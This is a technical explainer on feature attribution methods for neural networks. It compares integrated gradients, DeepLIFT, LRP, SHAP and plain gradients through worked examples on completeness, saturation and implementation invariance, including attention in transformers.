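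Finally, the total can be used to check the computation. A program approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, and the gap between the total of the scores and F(x) − F(x′) measures the error. For x₁·x₂ at (2, 3), taking the gradient at the end of each of 20 equal steps gives 3.15 for each feature, a total of 6.3, which is 5% too high. Taking it in the middle of each step gives exactly 6, even with a single step. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000, and they advise adding steps whenever the total is off. The check covers only numerical error, not how the output is divided among the features, since many different divisions have the same total.

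### What the total depends on

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output close to zero, but some networks have no baseline that achieves this for every class. In a two-class classifier, the two probabilities add up to 1 at every input, so at least one of them is ½ or more at the baseline. The scores for that class add up to the change in its probability between the baseline and the input.

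Some users average the scores over several baselines, often drawn at random from the data. Lelièvre and Chen do so because brain activity at rest is rarely zero. The averaged scores then add up to the output minus the average output at the baselines. For x₁·x₂ at (2, 3), the baseline (0, 0) gives the scores (3, 3) and the baseline (1, 1) gives (2, 3). Their average is (2.5, 3), which adds up to 5.5. This equals the output, 6, minus ½, the average of the baseline outputs 0 and 1.

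The total also depends on which output we choose to explain. Many classifiers convert the raw score, or logit, to a probability with the sigmoid function, which is ½ at a logit of 0 and levels off near 1 for large logits. Shrikumar and colleagues take a network whose logit is x₁ + x₂, with the reference (0, 0). At the input (50, 0) the probability is almost exactly 1, a rise of ½ from the reference, so x₁ scores 0.5 and x₂ scores 0. At (100, 100) the probability is again almost exactly 1. (The paper prints "close to 0", which is a slip.) The two features now share the same rise of ½ equally, so x₁ scores only 0.25, half its earlier score, even though its value has doubled.

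Integrated gradients gives the same numbers here, so the problem comes from completeness, not from a rule specific to DeepLIFT. The scores can add up to at most ½, however strong the evidence. If we explain the logit instead, the scores are (50, 0) at one input and (100, 100) at the other, so the score of x₁ doubles along with its value. Shrikumar and colleagues recommend the logit for this reason.

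The probability is also harder to integrate. On the line to (100, 100), it passes 0.99 within the first 3% of the distance, and the gradient is almost zero from then on. Taking the gradient at the end of each of 50 equal steps gives a total of 0.07 instead of 0.5, and even 300 steps give 0.42. Checking the total would reveal this error.

Logits have less familiar units than probabilities. The logit of a sigmoid is the logarithm of the odds, so a feature with a score of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds of the class. With more than two classes, the probability of one class depends on the raw scores of all of them. If a feature adds 4 to the raw score of every class, no probability changes, but the feature still scores 4 for each class. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the feature's average score over all classes, which here leaves zero.

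The probability is the right output to explain when the user needs to know what changed it, as a doctor might when a predicted risk goes from 10% to 30%. The logit is better for comparing the strength of evidence across inputs.

### The same idea under other names

Several methods have a property like completeness, but its name and the total that the scores add up to vary from method to method. The first section's investor with a pension illustrates the differences. Her predicted capital is $135,000. At the baseline, where she has no savings, it is just her $20,000 pension.

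| Name | Method | What the scores add up to | For the investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Integrated gradients | Output minus output at the baseline | $115,000 |
| Summation-to-delta | DeepLIFT | Output minus output at the reference | $115,000 |
| Efficiency | Shapley values | Output with all features present minus output with none | $115,000 |
| Conservation | Layer-wise relevance propagation | The output itself, counting any share that goes to bias terms | $135,000 |
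| Local accuracy | SHAP | Output minus the average prediction over background data | $40,000, if the average prediction is $95,000 |

Summation-to-delta is the same property as completeness, except that the baseline is called a "reference". DeepLIFT satisfies it by design in ordinary networks, but Ancona and colleagues point out that DeepLIFT can violate it when a network multiplies two units together, as the gates of some recurrent networks do. Their example is ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂), for which integrated gradients is still complete.

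Efficiency is a term from game theory, where it means that the players divide among themselves everything they earn together. In attribution, the players are the features. For x₁·x₂ at (2, 3), whichever feature joins second adds the whole 6, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature 3, the same as integrated gradients.

SHAP is a widely used family of methods based on Shapley values. Its scores usually add up to the difference between the model's prediction for this investor and its average prediction, so they explain why the prediction differs from a typical one. Averaging integrated gradients over baselines from the same background data gives the same total.

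Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) differs most, because it starts from the output itself and subtracts nothing. In the common version that Ancona and colleagues analyse, each unit divides its score among the terms of its weighted sum in proportion to their values, and the bias is one of those terms. The pension therefore gets $20,000 of the $135,000, and the investments get $115,000 as before. In the small ReLU network from the first section, the same rule gives x₁ a score of 3 and x₂ a score of 12, although the output is 12. The remaining −3 goes to the bias of −1 inside h₁. Ancona and colleagues show that the input scores of this version add up to the difference from a zero baseline if the network has no biases and its nonlinear functions return zero at zero. The output at the zero baseline is then zero, so LRP and integrated gradients divide the same total.

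## Plain gradients: why they fail sensitivity and what they are good for

The plain gradient takes the least compute of any attribution, and it satisfies implementation invariance. But it fails Sensitivity(a), as Sundararajan and colleagues show with a network that has one feature and one ReLU.

### The 2017 counterexample

The network computes

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

and the baseline is 0. At the baseline the ReLU returns 1, so f(0) = 0. At the input x = 2 the total inside the ReLU is −1, so the ReLU returns 0 and f(2) = 1. The output has risen by 1 and only x has changed, so Sensitivity(a) requires a non-zero score for x. But the ReLU is off at x = 2 and has slope 0 there, so the chain rule gives a gradient of (−1) × 0 × (−1) = 0.

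Gradient times input also fails, since 2 × 0 = 0. Integrated gradients recovers the contribution. The gradient is 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and 0 as x goes from 1 to 2, so its average is ½. The score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole rise in output.

Gradient times input gives the correct attribution for the same network at x = 0.5. The ReLU is active and the gradient is 1, so the product is 0.5, which equals the increase in the output.

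| Input x | Output | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Every row uses the same network and baseline, and the gradient fails only where the output has stopped rising. This levelling off, called saturation, therefore causes the failure.

Shrikumar and colleagues had made the similar point in 2016 that a ReLU can carry information even when it is off. In the counterexample, the output is 1 because the ReLU has switched off. The 2016 example has two inputs, and its output falls from 0.5 at the reference to 0.1 at (−1, −1), again because a ReLU has switched off. The gradients for both inputs are zero there, although the two inputs together caused the whole fall.

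Other local methods can fail in the same way. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to the network's outputs near the input, and Sundararajan and colleagues note that this region may not extend beyond the flat part of the function.

### Saturation and thresholds

The paper that introduced the current version of DeepLIFT gives two related examples. One is the network from the previous section whose output stops rising once x₁ + x₂ reaches 1. We can write it as 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), which is the 2017 counterexample with a second feature. At (1, 1) the ReLU is off and both gradients are zero, as were both leave-one-out scores, because neither a tiny step nor the removal of one feature lowers the output below 1.

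In the other example from the first section, a ReLU with a bias of −10, gradient times input can be far too large. At x = 9.9 the output, the gradient and gradient times input are all 0. At x = 10.1 the output is 0.1 and the gradient is 1, so gradient times input gives 10.1, about a hundred times the output. The difference, −10, is the bias. Integrated gradients gives 0.1, because the gradient is 1 only over the last 0.1 of the path from 0 to 10.1. Its score, like DeepLIFT's, grows continuously from 0 as x passes 10.

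Shrikumar and colleagues saw this thresholding effect in an experiment with artificial DNA sequences. They inserted the patterns to which two proteins bind and trained a network to recognise which were present. They then compared the score of each stretch of DNA with how closely it matched a pattern, measured in log-odds. Under gradient times input, the scores jumped at a match strength of about 7 and varied little among stronger matches, so weak chance matches could receive high scores. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT scores rose more gradually.

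### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation modify the gradient by changing how the signal passes back through a ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation stops the signal at any ReLU that is off. Deconvolution stops the signal when it is negative, whether or not the ReLU is on. Guided backpropagation stops it if the ReLU is off or the signal is negative.

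A negative signal at a unit means that the output would fall if the unit became more active. A method that discards negative signals can therefore miss the features that count against a prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues use the network

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

The output falls from 2 at the baseline (3, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1). Only x₂ has changed, so Sensitivity(a) requires a non-zero score for it. Both methods discard the signal of −1 that arrives at ReLU(x₂), and they do the same at every other input, so x₂ always scores zero. The plain gradient correctly gives x₂ a score of −1.

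Both methods also fail on 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 0.5, because the backward signal that reaches the ReLU is again −1. The plain gradient works at this point.

The appendix of the 2017 paper attributes these failures to the discarded negative signals, which explains them for both deconvolution and guided backpropagation. The main text instead claims that both methods pass a signal through a ReLU only if the ReLU is on, which would make them fail wherever the gradient does. As Shrikumar and colleagues describe the methods, that is true of guided backpropagation but not of deconvolution.

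### How little Sensitivity(a) asks

Sensitivity(a) applies only when the input and the baseline differ in exactly one feature, so it doesn't constrain attributions for an ordinary photograph against a black baseline. We can build a method that gives the whole change in output to the differing feature when there is only one, and returns gradient times input in every other case. This method satisfies Sensitivity(a), and it satisfies implementation invariance because it uses only the values and derivatives of F. Yet for any ordinary photograph it produces the same heat map as gradient times input, with the same faults.

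Sensitivity(a) covers every baseline, so it applies when we compare the photograph with a copy in which one pixel is different. But it only requires that the pixel's score not be zero, and the gradients of a large trained network are seldom exactly zero. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani et al., 2020) found that the gradient of an image classifier stays well above zero in size even where the output is almost constant. In such a network, the gradient is more likely to give a pixel a misleading score than a score of zero, and Sensitivity(a) does not forbid misleading scores.

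In practice, completeness rules out more bad attributions than Sensitivity(a) does. In the two-feature example at (1, 1), both features differ from the baseline, so Sensitivity(a) does not apply to the two zero scores, but they violate completeness because they should add up to 1. In the threshold example at x = 10.1, gradient times input gives a score of 10.1, which passes Sensitivity(a) because it is non-zero but violates completeness because the output has risen by only 0.1.

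Sarpong and Commey add that a zero baseline can satisfy Sensitivity(a) misleadingly on images. The method multiplies each pixel's gradient by its brightness, so the score mixes the pixel's importance to the model with its distance from black.

### How common is saturation?

In the experiment with thirty photographs that led to integrated gradients, the class probability levelled off every time. Sundararajan and colleagues found that the raw scores and the activity of the layers inside the network flattened too. Even photographs with a final probability well below 1 showed the effect. They hypothesize that training causes it, with the gradients of important features flattening only after the network has learned those features well, when the input lies far from the decision boundary. If they are right, gradients are least informative about contributions in accurate networks.

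Early results on smaller networks were more favourable to gradients. In 2017 Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to classify handwritten digits from MNIST with 99.2% accuracy. They tried to turn one digit into another, for example an 8 into a 3, by erasing up to a fifth of the pixels in the order each method ranked them, and measured how far the odds moved towards the new digit over 1,000 test images. Integrated gradients and gradient times input did about equally well, and computing the integral with 10 steps instead of 5 made no difference. The researchers concluded that saturation and thresholding are uncommon on MNIST. Guided backpropagation did poorly, perhaps because it discards negative gradients.

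Ancona and colleagues found that in one of their MNIST networks, the gradient at the input was close to the average gradient for each feature. In a very shallow network that classified film reviews as positive or negative, all the methods agreed, because each word contributed almost independently of the others.

The digits and film reviews were easy tasks for small networks. Miglani and colleagues later measured saturation in three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each of 2,500 photographs, they followed the raw score from a baseline of zero to the photograph and recorded the first point at which the score had covered 90% of its total change. They then computed integrated gradients separately for the stretches before and after that point and compared the overall size of the two sets of attribution scores.

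| Network | Share of the path needed for 90% of the change | Size of the scores from the flat stretch, relative to the rising stretch |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 28% | 2.5 times |
| ResNet-50 | 38% | 1.8 times |
| VGG-19 | 49% | 1.7 times |

In all three networks, the output changed little over at least half of the path. Saturation is therefore common in this kind of network, and MNIST was a poor guide to how common it is. But all three are image classifiers from the mid-2010s, and Miglani and colleagues call for tests on other datasets and architectures.

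The last column also shows a problem with integrated gradients. The flat stretch accounts for only a tenth of the change in output, but its scores are larger than those from the stretch where the output rises. This is consistent with completeness because positive and negative scores can cancel. Two pixels that score +5 and −5 together add nothing to the total, but both stand out on a heat map.

Miglani and colleagues found that the finished heat map resembled the one from the flat stretch more than the one from the rising stretch. They also compared the effects of removing the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring pixels. In all three networks, the scores from the rising stretch did best, the full integrated gradients scores came next, and those from the flat stretch did worst. Integrated gradients was meant to avoid gradients taken where the output is flat, but much of what it averages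 comes from there. Miglani and colleagues suggest ending the path at the 90% point, which keeps the scores close to complete.

Explaining the probability instead of the raw score sometimes reduces this noise. The gradient of a class probability p contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is ½ but about 0.01 when p is 0.99. This factor shrinks the gradients from the flat stretch where the network is almost certain. Miglani and colleagues warn that the reduction depends on the probability and doesn't work in general.

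*Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also reports that gradients are poor explanations where the output is flat and good ones where it is changing. In its main illustration, the gradient taken 2% of the way from the baseline to the input is an excellent explanation by itself. This is a visual judgement of one picture, but it suggests that where we take the gradient may matter more than whether we average it.

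### The question a gradient answers

A gradient measures how the output would respond to a small change in each feature at this input. At x = 2 in the 2017 counterexample, a small change in x does nothing, so the gradient is correctly zero. Zero is wrong only if we read it as the contribution of x compared with a baseline. Ancona and colleagues used the investor's two questions to draw this distinction between local and global attribution. They note that local attribution is the one to use for finding adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input that disrupt the output. They think that people who want an explanation usually want global attribution.

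*Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) describes gradients as measuring local sensitivity and path methods as accumulating it from a baseline. On this view, gradients fail Sensitivity(a) because the axiom compares an input with a baseline, while the gradient is computed at the input alone.

The plain gradient also needs no baseline, because it uses only the actual input. For integrated gradients, the choice of baseline can matter a great deal. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested integrated gradients on 500 ImageNet photographs, using a benchmark on which higher is better. The method scored 0.156 with a black image as the baseline, 0.272 with an image of average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. Sarpong and Commey also point out that the path from a zero baseline begins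 among inputs unlike the training data, where training has not constrained the gradients.

Some of the evidence against gradients depends on a baseline too. A deletion test has to replace the removed pixels with something, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that for linear models this choice decides which attribution method does best. Gradient times input and integrated gradients are both optimal if the test sets removed pixels to zero, but other methods are optimal if it replaces them with random noise. A test that blacks out pixels thus favours methods that multiply by the pixel's value.

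Shifting the input also leaves the gradient unchanged. Suppose one network computes 2x and receives x = 3. A second network receives the same quantity plus 10, so its input is z = 13, and it computes 2z − 20. Both return 6, and both have a gradient of 2. Gradient times input gives 6 for the first network and 26 for the second. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) uses shifts like this to criticise gradient times input, and finds that whether integrated gradients passes this test depends on the baseline. In this example, integrated gradients gives 6 for both networks if we shift the baseline with the input, but 26 for the second if we leave the baseline at zero.

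Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, argue that integrated gradients can misrepresent a network near the input. Their function equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives these scores:

| Input | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
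| (2, 2) | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 10 | 6 |

The function is 3x₁ + x₂ around all three inputs, so the gradient is (3, 1) and the output responds more to x₁ at each one. Integrated gradients ranks x₂ first at one input and x₁ first at another. Whether this change in ranking is a fault depends on the question, since x₂ did contribute more to the rise in output from (0, 0) to (1.5, 1.5). The example sets the function to 0 outside two regions, and no ReLU network could compute the resulting jumps, but x₁ + 3x₂ + 2·ReLU(x₁ − 1) − 2·ReLU(x₂ − 1) agrees with it in both regions and gives the same scores.

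"Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization" proves that, in general, no method with one score per feature can both keep its scores constant wherever a ReLU network is linear, as the gradient does, and account for the network's output. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. With n features, that function has n coefficients and a bias, so n constant scores cannot generally carry enough information to recover the output from the input.

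One approach is to score the biases as well. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, this gives 1 to the bias outside the ReLU and 0 to the bias inside it, without using a baseline. The scores add up exactly to the output, but x gets 0, so they don't show that the output is 1 rather than 0 because x is large enough to switch the ReLU off.

The most serious argument for gradients comes from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022). It concerns the use of attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed, such as whether a higher credit score would alter a loan applicant's predicted risk of default. Suppose F(x) = x/2 and G(x) is the smaller of 2x and 3 − x. Both are 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, so with the baseline 0 every complete method gives x a score of 1 for both. But F is rising at x = 2 and G is falling, so the score doesn't show whether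 raising x would raise the output. The gradient does, because it is ½ for F and −1 for G.

Their theorem extends this to models with many features. It covers every complete and linear method, including integrated gradients and SHAP, as long as the class of models is rich enough to contain such pairs, as neural networks are. A user who sees only the scores cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing at whether the output rises or falls with a feature. This is a worst-case result, so integrated gradients may still be a good guide for many networks. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets.

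A score of zero can mislead in the same way. If a function of one feature rises and then falls back to its starting value, a complete method gives that feature a score of zero even though the output is still changing. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the estimated benefit of the treatment, a conclusion they say does not follow.

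The gradient's advantage holds only for small changes to the input. At x = 2 in the 2017 counterexample, the gradient correctly predicts that the output stays the same if x drops to 1.9, but it doesn't show that the output halves if x drops to 0.5. Bilodeau and colleagues accept this limit, and for larger changes they recommend running the model many times on altered inputs and observing its outputs.

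## DeepLIFT and relevance propagation: why the network's construction matters

DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) aim to account for the whole output, or the whole change in it, with about as much computation as one gradient. But they can violate implementation invariance, which is Sundararajan and colleagues' main objection to both methods. Their counterexample holds for the version of DeepLIFT they tested, although their formula explaining it is wrong. Whether it holds for LRP depends on how the method treats biases.

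### The case for propagation

In the saturated network from the previous section, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), moving x from the baseline 0 to 2 lowers the ReLU's input from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The ratio of these changes is ½, although the ReLU's slope at x = 2 is 0. DeepLIFT uses this ratio where backpropagation uses the slope. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so x scores 2 × (−1) × ½ × (−1) = 1, which is the whole rise in the network's output.

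Propagation also passes the same total from each layer to the one below, apart from what goes to biases in some versions of LRP. A user can therefore stop at a hidden layer and read its units' contributions on the same scale as the output. The documentation of Kundaje Lab's *DeepLIFT*, the software published by the method's developers, recommends stopping early for some vision tasks, because a higher layer's scores can be more useful than pixel scores.

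DeepLIFT's practical advantage is speed. It needs one forward pass on the input, one on the reference and one backward pass, while integrated gradients usually needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations. The gap widens when a user averages over several references. With 10 references and 50 steps for each, integrated gradients takes 500 gradient calculations and DeepLIFT takes 10 backward passes.

Ancona and colleagues found that the scores from DeepLIFT and integrated gradients correlated very highly on most of their tasks, except on a recurrent network whose gates multiply units together. They concluded that DeepLIFT is a good and faster approximation of integrated gradients. Kundaje Lab reports the same from its own experience.

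### DeepLIFT's rules

DeepLIFT runs the network on the reference input and records the value of every unit. It then works with each unit's difference from its recorded value, written Δ. It uses two rules to divide the change in a unit's output among its inputs.

Linear rule: if y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, the contribution of xᵢ to Δy is wᵢ·Δxᵢ.

Rescale rule: if y = f(z) and z is the only input, the contribution of z is the whole of Δy.

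The bias b drops out of the linear rule because it is the same at the input and the reference. To combine the rules across layers, Shrikumar and colleagues define a multiplier, which is a contribution divided by the difference that produced it. The linear rule's multiplier is the weight wᵢ, and the Rescale rule's is Δy/Δz. As in the chain rule for derivatives, we multiply the multipliers along each route from a feature to the output, then add the products. The feature's score is this sum times Δxᵢ. If Δz is close to zero, the software uses the ordinary gradient to avoid dividing by a tiny number.

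In the small network from the first section, F = 3h₁ + 2h₂, moving from the baseline (0, 0) to (1, 2) raises the total inside h₁ from −1 to 4 and its output from 0 to 4. The multiplier of h₁ is therefore 4/5 = 0.8. The output of h₂ is 0 at both points, so its multiplier is 0. The scores are 1 × 1 × 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 for x₁ and 2 × 2 × 0.8 × 3 = 9.6 for x₂, the same as those of integrated gradients.

### Two networks for one function

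The 2017 counterexample uses these two networks:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The networks f and g differ only in where they subtract 1. Network f subtracts it inside the outer ReLU, after combining the x₁ and x₂ terms, and g subtracts it from x₁ inside the inner ReLU, before x₂ comes in.

The two networks compute the same function. If x₁ is at least 1, then ReLU(x₁) − 1 and ReLU(x₁ − 1) both equal x₁ − 1, so the outer ReLUs receive the same input. If x₁ is less than 1, then ReLU(x₁) − 1 is negative and ReLU(x₁ − 1) is zero. Subtracting ReLU(x₂) cannot make either value positive, so both networks return 0.

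At the input (3, 1) both return 1, and at the baseline (0, 0) both return 0. DeepLIFT nevertheless divides the rise of 1 differently:

| Step | Network f | Network g |
|---|---|---|
| Total inside the outer ReLU, baseline to input | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Multiplier of the outer ReLU | ½ | 1 |
| Multiplier of the inner ReLU on x₁ | 1 | ⅔ |
| Multiplier of the inner ReLU on x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| Score of x₁ | 3 × 1 × ½ = 1.5 | 3 × ⅔ × 1 = 2 |
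| Score of x₂ | −1 × 1 × ½ = −0.5 | −1 × 1 × 1 = −1 |

Integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks. On the line (3α, α), the function is 0 until α reaches ½ and 2α − 1 after that. Its gradient is (0, 0) over the first half and (1, −1) over the second. The average gradients along the line are ½ and −½, and multiplying them by 3 and 1 gives the scores.

Each pair of scores adds up to 1, so we can't use completeness to decide which pair is right. A user who sees only the scores would conclude that x₂ lowered the output twice as much in g as in f, although the two networks give the same output for every input.

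### Where the chain rule fails

Sundararajan and colleagues explain the failure by saying that the chain rule does not hold for "discrete gradients", their name for ratios of finite differences. If u feeds into v and v feeds into y, their printed formula says:

Δy/Δu ≠ (Δy/Δv) · (Δv/Δu)

But Δv appears in one numerator and one denominator on the right, so it cancels, and the two sides are equal whenever Δv is not zero. Finite differences therefore obey the chain rule for a single chain of units.

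A function of one feature therefore cannot provide a counterexample, because its only score must equal the whole change in output, however many units lie between input and output. A counterexample needs at least two features, so that the method has to split one finite change among them.

For very small changes, the split of the output change among the features is unique. Each feature gets its partial derivative times its own change, and the joint effects are too small to matter. For finite changes, the joint effects remain. In our example, raising x₁ alone from the baseline changes the output by 2, raising x₂ alone changes it by 0, and raising both changes it by 1. The interaction is therefore 1 − 2 − 0 = −1, which belongs to neither feature alone. In f, DeepLIFT assigns half of it to each feature, which turns (2, 0) into (1.5, −0.5). In g, it assigns all of it to x₂, which turns (2, 0) into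 (2, −1).

The reason is where each network subtracts the 1. In f, x₁ and x₂ enter the same ReLU together with the −1. That ReLU's input changes by 2 but its output changes by only 1, so the Rescale rule halves both contributions. In g, the 1 is subtracted from x₁ alone, which reduces it from 3 to 2. The outer ReLU's input and output then both go from 0 to 1, so the Rescale rule leaves the contributions unchanged.

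Ancona and colleagues describe the problem more accurately when they say that the chain rule does not hold in general for average gradients. DeepLIFT averages each unit's slope separately and then multiplies the averages, whereas integrated gradients multiplies the slopes at each point on the line and then averages the products. In g, the total inside the outer ReLU starts at 0, dips to −⅓ a third of the way along the line, and then climbs to 1, so the outer ReLU is off for the first half of the line. DeepLIFT uses only the endpoint values, 0 and 1, and gives the outer ReLU an average slope of 1.

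Both divisions are defensible. Integrating the gradient along a path that first raises x₁ from 0 to 3 and then raises x₂ from 0 to 1 gives (2, −1), the same scores DeepLIFT gives for g. But DeepLIFT doesn't use a fixed path, so the arrangement of the network's units determines which division it produces.

### The RevealCancel rule

Shrikumar and colleagues proposed a third rule for a reason unrelated to this example. For min(x₁, x₂) with a zero reference, the Rescale rule and integrated gradients both give all the credit to the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues call this misleading, because both inputs matter to a minimum. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function at (1, 3), where integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, "the critical variable", and a Shapley-type method gives ½ to each input. They consider it somewhat subjective which result is preferable.

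The RevealCancel rule separates the contributions that push a ReLU's total up from those that push it down. It averages the effect of the upward push when applied before the downward push and when applied after it, then does the same for the downward push. For min(x₁, x₂), this gives half the minimum to each input.

The rule also passes the 2017 test. In f, the outer ReLU starts from a total of −1 and receives an increase of 3 and a decrease of 1. If the increase comes first, the output rises from 0 to 2. If it comes second, the total goes from −2 to 1 and the output rises by 1. The average rise is 1.5, which leaves −0.5 for the decrease. In g, the ReLU starts from 0 and receives an increase of 2 and a decrease of 1. The two possible rises are again 2 and 1, so both networks get (1.5, −0.5).

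A simpler pair of networks, however, shows that RevealCancel also violates implementation invariance. Both compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the input is (2, 1) with a zero reference. In the first, the ReLU receives x₁ and x₂ directly, and the rule gives scores of (1.5, −0.5). In the second, an extra unit computes x₁ − x₂ and passes the result to the ReLU. The ReLU then receives a single positive contribution of 1, because the cancellation happens inside the extra unit, and the scores become (2, −1) even though the function is unchanged.

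### LRP and the bias

LRP calls the amounts it passes back "relevance". It starts from the output's own value, and each unit j divides its relevance Rⱼ among its inputs by this formula:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ xᵢwᵢⱼ / (Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ + bⱼ) · Rⱼ

*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* gives this as the basic rule. The ε-rule adds a small number ε to the denominator, matching its sign, so that the result does not become extremely large when the denominator is near zero. Under both rules, the bias bⱼ receives a share of the relevance, as in the pension example.

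At (3, 1), the outer ReLU of f has a total of 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 and a relevance of 1, so x₁ receives 3, and the bias and x₂ receive −1 each. In g, the outer total is 2 − 1 = 1, so the inner ReLU on x₁ receives 2 and x₂ receives −1. The inner ReLU's total is 3 − 1 = 2, equal to its relevance, so x₁ receives 3 and the bias receives −1. The scores for (x₁, x₂) are therefore (3, −1) in both networks.

Those figures differ from the 2017 paper's, which are (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. We get the paper's figures by leaving the bias out of the denominator, so that only the inputs share the relevance. In f, the inputs to the outer ReLU are then 3 and −1, which add up to 2, and each receives half its value. In g, they are 2 and −1, which add up to 1, so each receives its full value, and all of the inner ReLU's relevance goes to its single input. The results match DeepLIFT's because every ReLU in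 both networks outputs zero at the baseline, so LRP's values equal DeepLIFT's differences.

| Method | Scores for f | Scores for g | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel rule | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | 1 |
| LRP, bias takes a share | (3, −1) | (3, −1) | 2 |
| LRP, only the inputs share | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) | 1 |

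Ancona and colleagues prove that when all the nonlinear functions are ReLUs, the first version of LRP is the same as gradient times input. It therefore satisfies implementation invariance wherever the gradient exists, which is why f and g agree under it.

It has the faults of gradient times input instead. Its scores here add up to 2, although the output rose by 1, and it can fail Sensitivity(a). In 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the ReLU outputs 0, so it contributes nothing to the final sum and passes nothing back to x. Leaving out the bias does not help, because the ReLU's term is still 0. Sundararajan and colleagues write that LRP tackles the sensitivity problem by using a baseline, but neither version of the rule does so in this network.

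Functions other than ReLU cause a further problem. Ancona and colleagues show that LRP with the ε-rule amounts to replacing the slope of each nonlinear function with its output divided by its input. A sigmoid outputs about ½ near zero, so at an input of 0.01 this ratio is about 50, although the slope of a sigmoid never exceeds ¼. In their experiments with sigmoid networks, the scores were concentrated on a few features and meant little. DeepLIFT avoids this because it subtracts the reference value from both output and input before dividing.

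### Products and attention

DeepLIFT's published rules cover weighted sums and functions of one input, but not units that multiply two signals. Kundaje Lab describes three ways that software handles these products. The package DeepExplain, by Ancona and colleagues, uses the ordinary gradient. DeepSHAP, from the developers of SHAP, uses a rule based on Shapley values. A third implementation treats one factor as a fixed weight and gives all the credit to the other. For x₁·x₂ at (2, 3) with a zero reference, the attributions are (6, 6), (3, 3) and, if x₁ is the fixed weight, (0, 6). All three implementations are called DeepLIFT or build on it, but only the last two give attributions that add up to the output of 6.

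Products matter more now than in 2017 because transformers, the networks behind current language models, rely on them. A transformer uses attention to combine information across the words of a text. For each word, it computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It multiplies one word's query by every word's key to get match scores, which the softmax function turns into weights that add up to 1. The network then multiplies the values by these weights. Every factor in these products depends on the input.

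Two recent versions of LRP handle attention differently. CP-LRP (Ali et al., 2022) treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance to the values. AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) sends half to the values and half to the weights, then passes the weights' half through the softmax to the queries and keys.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that splitting relevance equally between the two factors of a product violates implementation invariance. Its example is x₁·x₂·x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If a network computes (x₁·x₂)·x₃, the last multiplication gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to x₁·x₂, which is then split equally between x₁ and x₂, so the scores are (6, 6, 12). If the network computes x₁·(x₂·x₃), the scores are (12, 6, 6). Leave-one-out gives 24 to each feature under either grouping, since setting any factor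 to zero makes the output zero. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives 8 to each.

You and colleagues then tested the effect on real images. They built two small attention networks without the softmax, so that the order of multiplication did not affect the output. One multiplied queries by keys first, and the other multiplied keys by values first. The networks shared the same weights and classified handwritten digits, shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels, with about 85% accuracy. The table gives the average correlations between scores:

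| Method | Between the two networks | With leave-one-out, one network | With leave-one-out, the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

AttnLRP's scores changed with the order of multiplication. Integrated gradients gave the same scores for both networks, as implementation invariance requires, but those scores correlated negatively with leave-one-out scores. The axiom doesn't guarantee agreement with other reasonable measures. The negative sign is somewhat uncertain because You and colleagues divided each image's scores by their total before correlating them. If the total is negative, that division reverses the sign of every score and therefore of the correlation.

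A standard transformer has a softmax between the two multiplications, so they can't be reordered as freely as in this test. You et al. claim only that standard attention may also violate the axiom.

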